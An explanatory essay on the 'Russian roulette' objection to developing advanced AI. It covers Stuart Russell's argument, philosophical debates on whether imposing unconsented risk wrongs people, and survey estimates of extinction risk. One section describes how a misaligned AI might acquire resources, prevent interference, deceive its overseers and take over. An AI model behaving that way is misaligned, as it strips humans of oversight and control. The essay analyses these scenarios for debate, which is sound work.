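# The "Russian roulette" objection to developing advanced AI under competitive pressure

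## What is the Russian roulette objection to building advanced AI?

The Russian roulette objection is a moral argument against building the most powerful artificial intelligence under present conditions. A few companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, and some of their leaders have said that it might kill everyone. Proponents of the objection argue that nobody has the right to take this gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it.

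Its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote one of the standard textbooks on AI. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, Russell said that the heads of AI companies "are playing Russian roulette with every human being". He pictured them walking into people's houses, putting a gun to the children's heads and pulling the trigger, hoping to get very rich if the chamber is empty. He also objected that they had not asked the public's permission.

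### Where the comparison came from

In Russian roulette, a player loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at their own head. Writers on human extinction used the game as a comparison well before the current AI companies existed. *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (Lofthouse 2020), a profile of the philosopher Toby Ord, quotes the cosmologist Martin Rees, who in 2003 called a gamble at those odds "blazingly foolish". Ord put the chance that humanity fails to get through the next hundred years at about one in six, with AI the largest contributor at one in ten. In this older use, humanity is risking its own survival, and the objection is that doing so is imprudent.

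Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the game to AI in Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They argued that nobody can solve the problem of controlling a self-improving AI. Control, they reasoned, would require people to explain the system's choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. But present systems are black boxes whose choices people can't explain, and predicting exactly what a far more intelligent system will do would take comparable intelligence, so people would have neither explanations nor predictions to verify. They considered work on "safer AI" better than nothing, but said it amounts to roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber".

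This conclusion seems too strong, because failing to foresee each act of a superintelligent system does not by itself show that nobody could establish limits on what it will do. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves but can predict quite safely that it will follow the rules and win. Russell, for one, believes that safe superhuman AI is possible and has spent the past decade working on it.

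Russell used other comparisons before Russian roulette. Fortune (2023) reported that at a public event in September 2023 he asked the audience whether they would board a plane that no one had tested, and complained that sandwiches face more regulation than AI. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), submitted to a US Senate forum that December, compared AI with nuclear power, aviation and medicines, where the maker has to show regulators that the product is safe. It called further progress at current levels of safety "an unacceptable risk" but did not mention Russian roulette. Two years later, on the podcast, he said that the companies were, by their own account, taking a risk of extinction worse than the odds in Russian roulette, and doing so "without our permission".

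Hunt and Yampolskiy had objected to the odds and to placing the burden of proof on the public instead of the companies. Russell added the objection that the companies are playing Russian roulette with other people's lives without their permission.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that for governments to let private entities "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was "a total dereliction of duty" (AFP, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reported the remark in Fortune the next day. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, similarly said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

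### How advanced AI might kill everyone

In this debate, a developer is a company or laboratory that trains the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Russell and many developers also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension.

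Russell begins his case for worrying by pointing out that humans could wipe out gorillas within weeks, and that gorillas have no say in the matter, because humans are better at bringing about what they want. A species that builds something more capable than itself may put itself in the gorillas' position. The machine wouldn't need to be conscious for this to happen, just as a chess program on a phone doesn't need to be conscious to beat people.

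Greater ability would do no harm if a machine's goals matched what people want. The worry is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Russell's Senate statement describes two ways this could happen. In one, people specify the wrong goal, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. In a mild case of this, designers told social media algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to manipulate users. The other way applies to language models, the systems behind modern chatbots. Developers train these largely to imitate human text, through an enormous number of small adjustments to billions or trillions of numerical settings. The process may give a model goals that nobody chose and that nobody can reliably identify by examining the finished system.

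Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so a capable system has reason to acquire resources, prevent interference and, where it helps, deceive the people in charge. It can do this without a body, because software can send email, buy goods and services (including made-to-order DNA) and hire people to do physical work. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a Toronto lecture in which Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described how this could end. In an AI takeover, he said, AI systems with their own goals "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He considered the risk of this within three years high, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after.

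The vaguest part of the extinction scenario is how the last humans would die. Russell mentions an engineered pathogen and nuclear war, then adds that these are only the methods humans already know about, and that a dodo could not have said how it would go extinct either. His point about the limits of imagination is fair, but it also means that nobody can check an estimate of the risk by examining each step.

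### The objection as an argument

Russell has not set the objection out in numbered premises, but a reasonable reconstruction runs as follows.

1. Building transformative AI or superintelligence, as developers now go about it, carries a serious chance of killing everyone.
2. Imposing such a chance on people without their permission wrongs them, unless there is a special justification.
3. The people exposed have not given permission.
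4. Neither the benefits of AI, nor necessity, nor anyone's authority supplies the justification.

Therefore the work is impermissible.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so someone who rejects it has to say which premise fails.

Critics attack the claim about danger most openly. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction by AI a story that the AI industry has imposed. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Russell usually supports the claim by noting that developers concede it, and that some of their leaders put the risk at 25% or more. This works well against those developers, but much less well for a reader who thinks they are mistaken. The argument about misalignment has to persuade that reader without the developers' concession.

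The central moral claim is that exposing people to such a chance wrongs them. Philosophers call exposing others to a chance of harm through one's own actions "risk imposition". Banning all risk imposition would be absurd, since everyone who drives a car imposes some risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it. The objection as worded above therefore covers only a serious chance of killing everyone, and it leaves room for a justification. Where to draw that line, and whether a risk wrongs anyone if the harm never happens, are harder questions than the image of a gun suggests.

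"Did they ask us? No" is hard to dispute factually, since nobody has held a world vote on superintelligence. A defender of the developers might say that citizens give permission indirectly, through governments that allow the work. Even if that is true for Americans and Chinese, most of the people exposed to the risk live in other countries.

The objection claims that developers have no justification available, so a single valid justification would answer it. A developer might point to the benefits, which Russell grants could be enormous; he has put the economic value of AGI at $15 quadrillion. A developer might also argue that the work is necessary because less careful rivals would otherwise develop advanced AI first, or that a lawful government's approval gives them the authority to proceed. Most of the serious replies to the objection try to establish one of these justifications.

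Russell's conclusion is also narrower than the roulette image suggests. He told the World Economic Forum that companies should not be building AGI "unless they already have a solution" to the problem of keeping control of it. When the podcast host asked whether he would press a button that stopped all progress in AI, he answered "Not yet", because he still sees a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. So his objection no longer applies if developers first learn how to make the systems safe. Hunt and Yampolskiy's objection would still apply, because they think developers cannot learn this.

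### Claims that travel with the objection

The Russian roulette objection is that AI developers violate the rights of the people they endanger. People who raise it, including Russell, often mix it with other complaints, but evidence for one complaint does not always support another.

One of these complaints is that the gamble is a bad bet. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has said that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable", as Fortune (2025) reported. His objection weighs the size of the loss against its probability and does not depend on consent. A gamble can be open to either complaint without the other. A stranger who bets someone's savings without asking does wrong even if the odds heavily favour the owner, while an adult who plays Russian roulette alone makes a terrible bet but violates nobody else's rights. Showing that AI is a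 good bet for humanity would therefore not be enough to answer Russell, though it would certainly help.

Russell made a separate charge in New Delhi, that governments fail in their duty by allowing the gamble. A government could be at fault even if every developer had a good excuse. If competition leaves developers unable to stop, more of the duty falls on whoever can stop them all at once. Russell recounts a conversation with the head of a leading AI company who saw a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because governments would then regulate. The executive had already talked to those governments and believed that nothing less would persuade them to.

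Another charge is that developers are inconsistent if they build a technology they say could cause human extinction. Current Affairs makes this charge in the headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Many AI researchers and industry leaders have acknowledged the danger, signing a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. But a developer could remove the inconsistency by no longer admitting the danger, which would make nobody safer. The admission and the work also may not conflict, since a person can believe that a technology is deadly and also believe, rightly or wrongly, that the danger is smaller with them involved. The objection about rights applies equally to a developer who has never mentioned extinction, provided that the danger is real and the developer ought to know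 it.

### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

The analogy fits best in that the worst outcome is final. A player who hits the loaded chamber gets no second attempt, and neither would humanity if advanced AI caused its extinction. No one would be left to compensate. The analogy is looser on other points.

- One loaded chamber in six is a 16.7% chance. Ord's figure for AI is lower than that, the highest figures from company leaders are above it, and Hunt and Yampolskiy's is close to certainty. The exact fraction probably matters less than it seems to, since someone who aims a revolver with a hundred chambers at a stranger also does wrong. The unit matters more. Roulette odds apply to each pull, and a player who spins again every time has slightly less than an even chance of surviving four. Estimates for AI usually cover the whole enterprise over years or decades, so it would be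 a mistake to apply them afresh to each new model.

- In roulette the odds are known, because anyone can count the chambers. For AI there is no record of past trials to count, and the numbers are personal judgements on which informed people differ enormously. They also depend on what people do next. No amount of care improves a spin of the cylinder, whereas research on safety might take the bullet out altogether.

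- The gun points at others. Here Russell has changed the game, since the traditional player risks only his or her own life and does so willingly. What he describes is nearer to firing at bystanders, and as a charge against developers that is worse than Russian roulette. Developers do stand in the line of fire too; Russell remarks that they are risking their own lives and those of their families. This may be evidence that they are sincere. It does not amount to permission from anybody else, any more than a drunk driver's presence in the car excuses the danger to the passengers.

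- The game produces nothing useful. At most, money changes hands. Advanced AI might produce new medicines and great wealth, and some of the people in danger from it would otherwise die of diseases that it could cure. This is the largest strain on the comparison, and it is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to compare superintelligence to risky surgery. Russell's wording hides the point by describing the prize only as riches for the person with the gun.

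- The player could simply stop. A lone player who puts the revolver down ends the danger, and a developer who stops may not. The chief executives want to "disarm", Russell told AFP, but cannot do it "unilaterally" because their investors would fire them. Losing a job is not the same as having no choice, and each of them remains free to walk away. What none of them can do alone is remove the threat. A more accurate picture would have several players with revolvers trained on the same crowd, each of whom expects the others to go on firing.

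## Does putting someone at risk wrong them if no harm follows?

The Russian roulette objection to building superintelligence works only if the gamble is wrong in itself, whatever the outcome. The public may seem to have no grounds for complaint if everyone survives, and nobody would be left to complain if everyone died. Philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether imposing a risk is wrong in itself, and one of their standard examples is a game of Russian roulette.

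Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes someone who plays one round of Russian roulette with the revolver aimed at a sleeping person's head. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never finds out and so feels no fear. Philosophers call this a "pure" risk, because the harm doesn't happen and the person exposed to it doesn't know. Almost everyone thinks the shooter acted wrongly. Smith points out that no amount of pleasure could justify the act, a bystander could use force to stop it, and the state could punish it, all of which usually indicates that somebody's rights are at stake. But the sleeper is no worse off than if the shooter had stayed at home, so it is hard to say what the sleeper's complaint is.

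### Fear and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why a society should forbid people to infringe each other's rights, rather than allow this and make them pay full compensation afterwards. Part of his answer was that allowing it would cause fear. If the law let anyone break a stranger's arm and then pay for it, people would fear attack even if they trusted that they would be paid. Most would never be attacked, so nobody would owe them compensation for this fear. The fear comes from the general permission, and only a ban removes it. Nozick also noted that no payment can compensate for some injuries, most obviously death.

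This explains why a society would ban roulette on sleeping people, but not what this sleeper, who was never afraid, can complain of. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, makes the problem harder by supposing that the shooter plays one round and never does it again. If she confessed the next morning, her victim might well be distressed, buy a lock or move house. But pulling the trigger was already wrong before any of these effects, which might never have happened.

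### Is a risk itself a harm?

The sleeper has a complaint if the exposure itself counts as a harm, as *Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein 2003) argues. On this view, someone who imposes an unwanted risk thwarts the other person's preference not to bear it, and so leaves them worse off even if nothing else happens. The view would be convenient if true, because law and moral theory already use harm to help settle what the state may forbid, how strong a right is and how much force a defender may use.

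Bowen has two main objections. The first is that frustrating a desire is bad for someone only if they wanted the thing for its own sake. A man who hopes for snow because he wants to ski gains nothing from the snow if he never goes skiing. Similarly, the sleeper wants to avoid the risk of a bullet because of what a bullet would do, so on Bowen's view the risk was not bad for the sleeper if no bullet came.

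The second objection is that if risk is itself a harm in proportion to its size, two people can end up with different totals of harm after the same injury. Suppose one victim faces a 50% chance of an electric shock and another a 25% chance, and the shock would do each of them 100 units of harm. The risk alone does them 50 and 25 units of harm. If both then get the shock, their totals rise to 150 and 125. Finkelstein answers that the harm of the shock includes the earlier harm of the risk, so both end at 100. Bowen replies that the shock would then make the first victim only 50 units worse off and the second 75, which is just as strange.

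Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, instead describes the loss as a loss of freedom. On this account, people are autonomous only if they have enough acceptable options. Someone who sets a trap on a path removes the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it, and imposing a risk can remove options in the same way. Oberdiek accepts that not every risk does so, since a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from a city dweller who never goes there.

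This view also has trouble with the sleeper. Someone who is asleep isn't choosing anything, so it is unclear which option the shooter took away. Bowen adds that a baby, or a person with advanced dementia, may have no autonomy to reduce, yet playing roulette on them is plainly wrong. In a review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, Anthony Sebok also doubted that a risk nobody notices limits anyone's autonomy. Oberdiek's account seems to fit dangers people would avoid if they knew about them, such as traps and polluted wells, better than it fits Russian roulette.

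Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), asks when the supposed harm would begin. In his example, a lottery machine holds 20 balls and fires a gun at a man on a park bench if it draws number 13. There is no risk before anyone switches the machine on, and the outcome is settled once a ball has come out, so the risk could only harm the man while the balls are tumbling. Suppose a perfect predictor knows during this time that number 13 will not come up. A guardian of the man's interests who heard the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself was doing no harm.

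Stefánsson (2024) replied in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* that a risk can harm someone, given the right understanding of objective probability. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, also argues that unwanted risks can harm the people who bear them. Stefánsson illustrates pure risk with a woman whose heart condition could kill her under stress, but who never meets that stress and never learns of the condition. Arguably, she was worse off than someone with a sound heart. The Russian roulette objection doesn't depend on whether pure risks are harms, though, because Rowe and Bowen both accept that imposing a pure risk can be wrong even if it harms no one.

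### Wrong without harm

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, thought that the shooter acts wrongly but does no harm and infringes no right. Infringing a right means acting against it, with or without good reason, and an infringement without sufficient reason is a violation.

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson explains why she doubts that people have a right not to be put at risk. She imagines a landowner who throws a log onto the highway. One neighbour walks there every morning, so perhaps the landowner has infringed that neighbour's right. But another resident is in Hong Kong, and might have changed plans, flown home and tripped over the log. If every imposed risk infringes a right, the landowner has infringed the rights of everyone who could possibly have got there. If the right covers only high risks, we have to decide how high, and which harm to measure, since someone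 who trips might get a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck.

Thomson thought the roulette case could be explained without a right against being put at risk. On her view, the shooter acted wrongly by imposing a high risk of death on the sleeper when nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. Applied to AI, this would support a charge of wrongdoing but weaken Russell's complaint about permission. When people consent to something, they usually release someone from a duty owed to them. If the sleeper had no right against the risk, it is harder to explain why their permission should matter so much.

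Thomson's earlier essay "Imposing Risks" (1986) shows how judgements of an act and its result can differ. In her example, she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that turning on the stove was permissible, but that she ought not to have caused the death. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected that both cannot be true, and rejected the claim about the death. On his view, whether an act is wrong depends on the risk it carries at the time, as the Russian roulette objection also assumes.

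McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defended a right that Thomson rejected, the right against any imposed risk of harm. He argued that people have this right because it explains much of what they already believe about risk. For example, it explains why experimenters need a person's consent before exposing them to radiation, and why a victim may use force against a roulette player but not against someone who is merely rude.

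McCarthy thinks infringing the right can be permissible if the person exposed consents, or if a good result sufficiently outweighs the burden on them. The burden is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 10 units of welfare is as heavy as a 1% chance of losing 100. A heavier burden requires a greater good. The pleasure of a country drive can justify a minute risk to people near the road, but speeding requires a reason such as having a critically injured passenger. McCarthy thinks no amount of good could justify some very heavy burdens, such as a high dose of radiation, leaving aside special cases such as self-defence.

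On this view, the sleeper has a complaint even without being frightened or injured, because the shooter imposed, without permission or good reason, a risk that the sleeper had a right not to bear. Bowen suggests that people may also have a similar right that others not come close to harming them. The shooter came close to killing the sleeper, who would have died if the cylinder had stopped one place further round.

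### The paralysis problem

A right against having risk imposed on you seems to forbid too much. If imposing any risk violates a right, and nobody may ever violate a right, people can do almost nothing. They couldn't drive, fly or even make toast, since a toaster can start a fire that kills a neighbour. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls this the Paralysis Problem and argues that it seems to defeat the right unless someone can say how much risk is too much.

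The obvious fix is to limit the right to risks above some high threshold. Smith describes two difficulties with this. The first arises if the threshold is one in 500,000 and the shooter picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The chance of killing the sleeper is then one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but most people would still want to stop the shooter.

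The other difficulty comes from spreading a risk over many people. Suppose a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, giving his one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, giving each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. If a risk infringes someone's right only above a threshold somewhere between those figures, then only dumping in the pond does so. Yet if the million risks are independent, dumping in the river has nearly a two-in-three chance of harming somebody.

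McCarthy keeps the right against every risk, however small, and avoids paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. If someone suddenly needs a drug to survive and its owner is away on holiday, they may take some and compensate the owner later. This infringes the owner's right but does not violate it. Driving would similarly be permissible because its benefits outweigh the small burden on each bystander.

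Critics reply that if a wish for toast is enough to justify infringing a neighbour's right, the right seems to count for very little. McCarthy also needs to explain why a Sunday drive is permissible while roulette with a million chambers isn't, if both impose the same risk and give the same pleasure. He suggests that the shooter intends the risk, while the driver only foresees it. Smith answers with the example of a man whose toaster is broken, and who agrees to play low-risk roulette on a neighbour because somebody has offered him toast in return. The man wants only the toast, but he has hardly behaved better than someone who plays for the thrill.

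Nozick thought the difference was the value of the activity, since driving, mining and running trains are useful and normal parts of life. Smith also doubts this, because making toast would not become like roulette if toasters were rare, and roulette would not become acceptable if it were an old village custom. Smith instead asks how abnormal the harm would be. A bullet can come up in a revolver without anything unusual happening, whereas a toaster kills the neighbours only if something goes badly wrong.

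In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that people have a general right not to be put at risk by others. He allows an exception, based on exchange, when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from being able to use the roads. The sleeper gains nothing from the shooter's game, even if more revolvers are added.

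This seems the most promising way around paralysis, because it takes into account what the exposed person gets in return. But it is still hard to decide what counts as fair and which alternative to use when judging whether someone has an advantage. A child who walks to school may gain from a society with cars compared with one that has no transport, but not compared with one that has good trams.

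### What the accounts imply for AI development

Suppose a developer builds superintelligence despite a serious chance of extinction, and everything turns out well. Only someone who judges acts purely by their actual results would have to say that the developer did nothing wrong. McCarthy grants that this view has a lot in its favor, but it also implies that the lucky roulette player did nothing wrong, which few people will want to accept.

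On McCarthy's view, the developer has infringed the rights of everyone alive, however small the chance was. Whether this also violates their rights depends on the size of the chance and the good at stake. A cure for a common disease might justify a one-in-a-billion chance. At one in ten, the burden on each person looks much more like the radiation that no benefit could justify. McCarthy excuses people from seeking consent where asking would be too onerous, as asking eight billion people certainly would be, but this excuse applies only if the benefits already justify the risk.

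Extinction also removes the usual means of compensation. McCarthy argues that most people who impose risks can meet their duty by promising to pay if the harm happens, as motorists do through insurance. A developer could in principle pay everyone in advance instead, which McCarthy also counts as compensation for bearing a risk. Unlike the sleeper, many members of the public are afraid. This gives them a complaint of the kind Nozick described, but it cannot be the main one, because developers could reduce the fear by hiding the danger.

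On a threshold view, or on Thomson's, developers act wrongly only if the chance is high. They cannot lower it by spreading it over more people, as the man at the river can. A 5% chance that AI kills everyone is a 5% chance of death for each person. At very low odds, however, a threshold gives a strange result. If the chance of extinction were one in a million and the threshold stood above that, the work would infringe nobody's right, although the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000. (How high a chance is too high is a question for the next section.)

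By Smith's test of abnormality, building superintelligence could be wrong even if the odds of catastrophe are low. If misalignment is an ordinary product of present training methods, as Russell fears, a catastrophe would not require anything unusual to go wrong, and building superintelligence would be more like choosing among the 100,000 revolvers than making toast. It would be more like making toast if a catastrophe required several independent safeguards to fail.

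Oberdiek's account is harder to apply. A trap makes one path unsafe and leaves others open, whereas extinction would reach people on every path. The risk of extinction might therefore remove every safe option, or it might leave people's choices unchanged unless the catastrophe happens. The first reading seems closer to what Oberdiek had in mind, at least if the chance of extinction is large, because nobody can choose a life without the danger.

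AI development currently fails Hansson's rule, even if it ends well. A farmer in Bolivia exposes the staff of an AI company to no comparable danger, and no arrangement guarantees the farmer a share of the gains. Developers would answer that new medicines and cheaper goods will reach everyone in time. The rule could permit the work if developers guaranteed this in advance and the risk were low enough that each person exposed could expect to benefit overall. The rule also raises the questions of whether the gamble could be justified to each person individually and whether people would also have to agree to it.

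### Chances in the world and chances on the evidence

The risk from AI can't be calculated by counting, as it can with the chambers of a revolver, so it matters what kind of chance the estimates describe. Some chances are features of the world. On one common account, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing tails because the share of tails approaches one half as the tosses continue. Other chances describe how strongly someone believes something, or how strongly the evidence supports it.

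Rowe uses another revolver case to separate the risk on a person's evidence from the actual risk. Beth loads what she reasonably believes is a single bullet, aims at a man on a bench and pulls the trigger, but she has in fact loaded a blank. On her evidence, the chance of killing him is one in six, but the actual chance is zero. Rowe thinks she wrongs him anyway.

AI developers may be in Beth's position. Figures such as Ord's one in ten are degrees of belief, not frequencies. Whether a particular way of training produces a system that turns against people may also be fixed already, like the bullet's position once the cylinder has stopped, even though nobody can yet check.

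Finkelstein's account depends on objective chance, so nobody can use it to say whether the public has already been harmed. Thomson's view has a related difficulty, because she thinks what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, known or unknown. She defends this with the example of a man about to flip a light switch that will, by a freak coincidence, burn his neighbour. It would be absurd to tell him that he ought not to flip it if we warn him of the danger, but may flip it if we keep quiet. The example is persuasive, but it includes someone who knows the facts. Nobody knows them in the case of superintelligence, so advice to act on the facts doesn't help a developer decide what to do.

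It therefore seems better to judge developers by the evidence. Adler (2003) argued in *Risk, Death and Harm* that regulators have no moral basis for relying on frequencies. McCarthy judges an act by its expected consequences, and Oberdiek, in later work that Rowe discusses, asks what risk a reasonable person would see in the available evidence. Neither a developer's sincere optimism nor a critic's sincere fear is enough to decide whether the developer passes that test.

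Given the present disagreement among experts, a reasonable person might estimate the chance of catastrophe as a wide range instead of a single number. That would leave room for dispute about a developer who thinks the danger is remote, but much less about one whose own chief executive puts the chance at 25%.

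## How likely is extinction, and how much risk would be too much?

The 25% comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In 2023 he put the odds at 10% to 25% that things would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). This isn't quite an estimate of extinction, because a collapse that left a billion survivors would also fit the description. The quoted statement also has no time limit.

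In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, quotes this post and another by Samuel Marks, an Anthropic engineer, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

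Other individual estimates run from almost nothing to near certainty. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks catastrophe from AI is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) writes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. He adds that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor agree to slow it down.

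Surveys of researchers give lower typical figures. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

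In a newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if no new safeguards were added. These figures don't measure the risk of extinction, because "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a severe hurricane can cause losses that large. For extinction itself, Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance from AI at roughly 3% this century.

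O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, well behind malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs. This is good evidence of researchers' priorities, but not of how likely they think extinction is. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake videos, because these already exist.

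### How people arrive at these numbers

Most estimates of extinction risk are figures that people name after thinking about the question. Insiders call such a figure a person's "p(doom)", for the probability of doom. Hinton, who has one himself, told CNN that anybody who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess".

Even when a formal model's formula is sound, someone still has to guess the underlying risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats loss of control over AI as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the guess is 1% a month, the hazard adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

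Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more closely than researchers do, but this doesn't settle how likely extinction is, because they have probably absorbed the published polls. In 18% of their explanations, they referred to surveys, experts or similar sources.

Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. "Doom" can mean that everyone dies, that civilisation collapses, or that people lose control of their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that collapse does not imply extinction, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. The estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, while the tournament's 3% covers most of a century. Williams's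 70% also depends on a condition that governments could change.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated when AI would be able to do people's work, and two descriptions of that milestone produced median dates more than 69 years apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The choice of respondents can also affect the estimate. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of around 50% on nearly the same question that researchers had answered with 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, partly to a change in the question, and partly to two years of progress in AI.

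O'Donovan and colleagues think such surveys shouldn't ask for probabilities, because asking for them implies that researchers have special knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are. They have a point, since knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make anyone good at forecasting extinction. But a decision about whether to build advanced AI relies on some view of the odds, even if nobody states it. The estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a 5% chance from a 15% chance, but they make it hard to treat the chance as negligible unless the people who gave them share the same mistake.

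### The case that the danger is overstated

Newport thinks they are making one. In his view, "AI" in Hubinger's post can only refer to agents, programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to do next and then do it. Millions of programmers use agents without trouble. The agents that worry him have hacking tools, few safety checks, a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, and days to run without supervision. Newport expects such agents to do real damage, but he doesn't believe they can become superintelligent on their own, because the abilities of language models are more uneven than company announcements suggest. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents at almost no cost to projected revenue.

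That last point is more a criticism of the companies than of the estimate, since Hubinger was presumably forecasting what companies will do, not what they could do. The claim about limited abilities is also quickly becoming outdated. A month after Newport wrote, OpenAI published a collection of AI results in mathematics, and Klainerman cites a Le Monde headline in which a researcher complains that the company has "annihilated my field of research". Success in mathematics makes agents' present weaknesses a poor reason for confidence about the next decade, though it doesn't show that agents will escape control.

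Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the warnings are too vague to assess. Risk analysts often multiply a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is. The people giving the warnings are clear that every human life is exposed, but they say little about the hazard or the vulnerability. Benthall argues that if AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, and virologists know more than AI researchers about whether such a virus is possible. If it is, somebody may eventually make one without AI, so the sensible response is to invest in public health and in laws against making such viruses.

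Benthall is right that an estimate of extinction risk depends on facts from other sciences, and few people who give estimates show that they have checked those facts. His conclusion is less convincing. If AI brings a supervirus forward by twenty years, the world loses twenty years in which it could have built defences. A misaligned system could also try several methods and adapt when one failed, which no virus can do. Benthall recognises that an AI that dominates humanity for its own ends is a separate worry. He answers that people are diverse and resilient, and could sabotage the supply of energy and parts such a system would need. That is plausible for a system about as capable as a hostile state, but less so for one that foresees the sabotage.

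The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, takes neither side. He had long worried more about climate change, and he admits that he avoided the subject of AI risk partly for fear of the moral responsibilities it might bring. By October 2026 he had concluded that his old arguments for dismissing the risk were the obvious ones, which people who know the subject can answer. One was that an AI couldn't want to kill anyone unless it had wants of its own. He doesn't offer a probability and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. He nevertheless joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, because the stakes are so high. This seems a fair response to the evidence, since he treats his uncertainty about the size of the danger as a reason to look into it.

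### If the developers are wrong about the danger

Newport doubts the extinction risk but still condemns AI companies for building something they say could kill everyone. Whether this position is consistent depends on why the companies' estimate of the risk is wrong.

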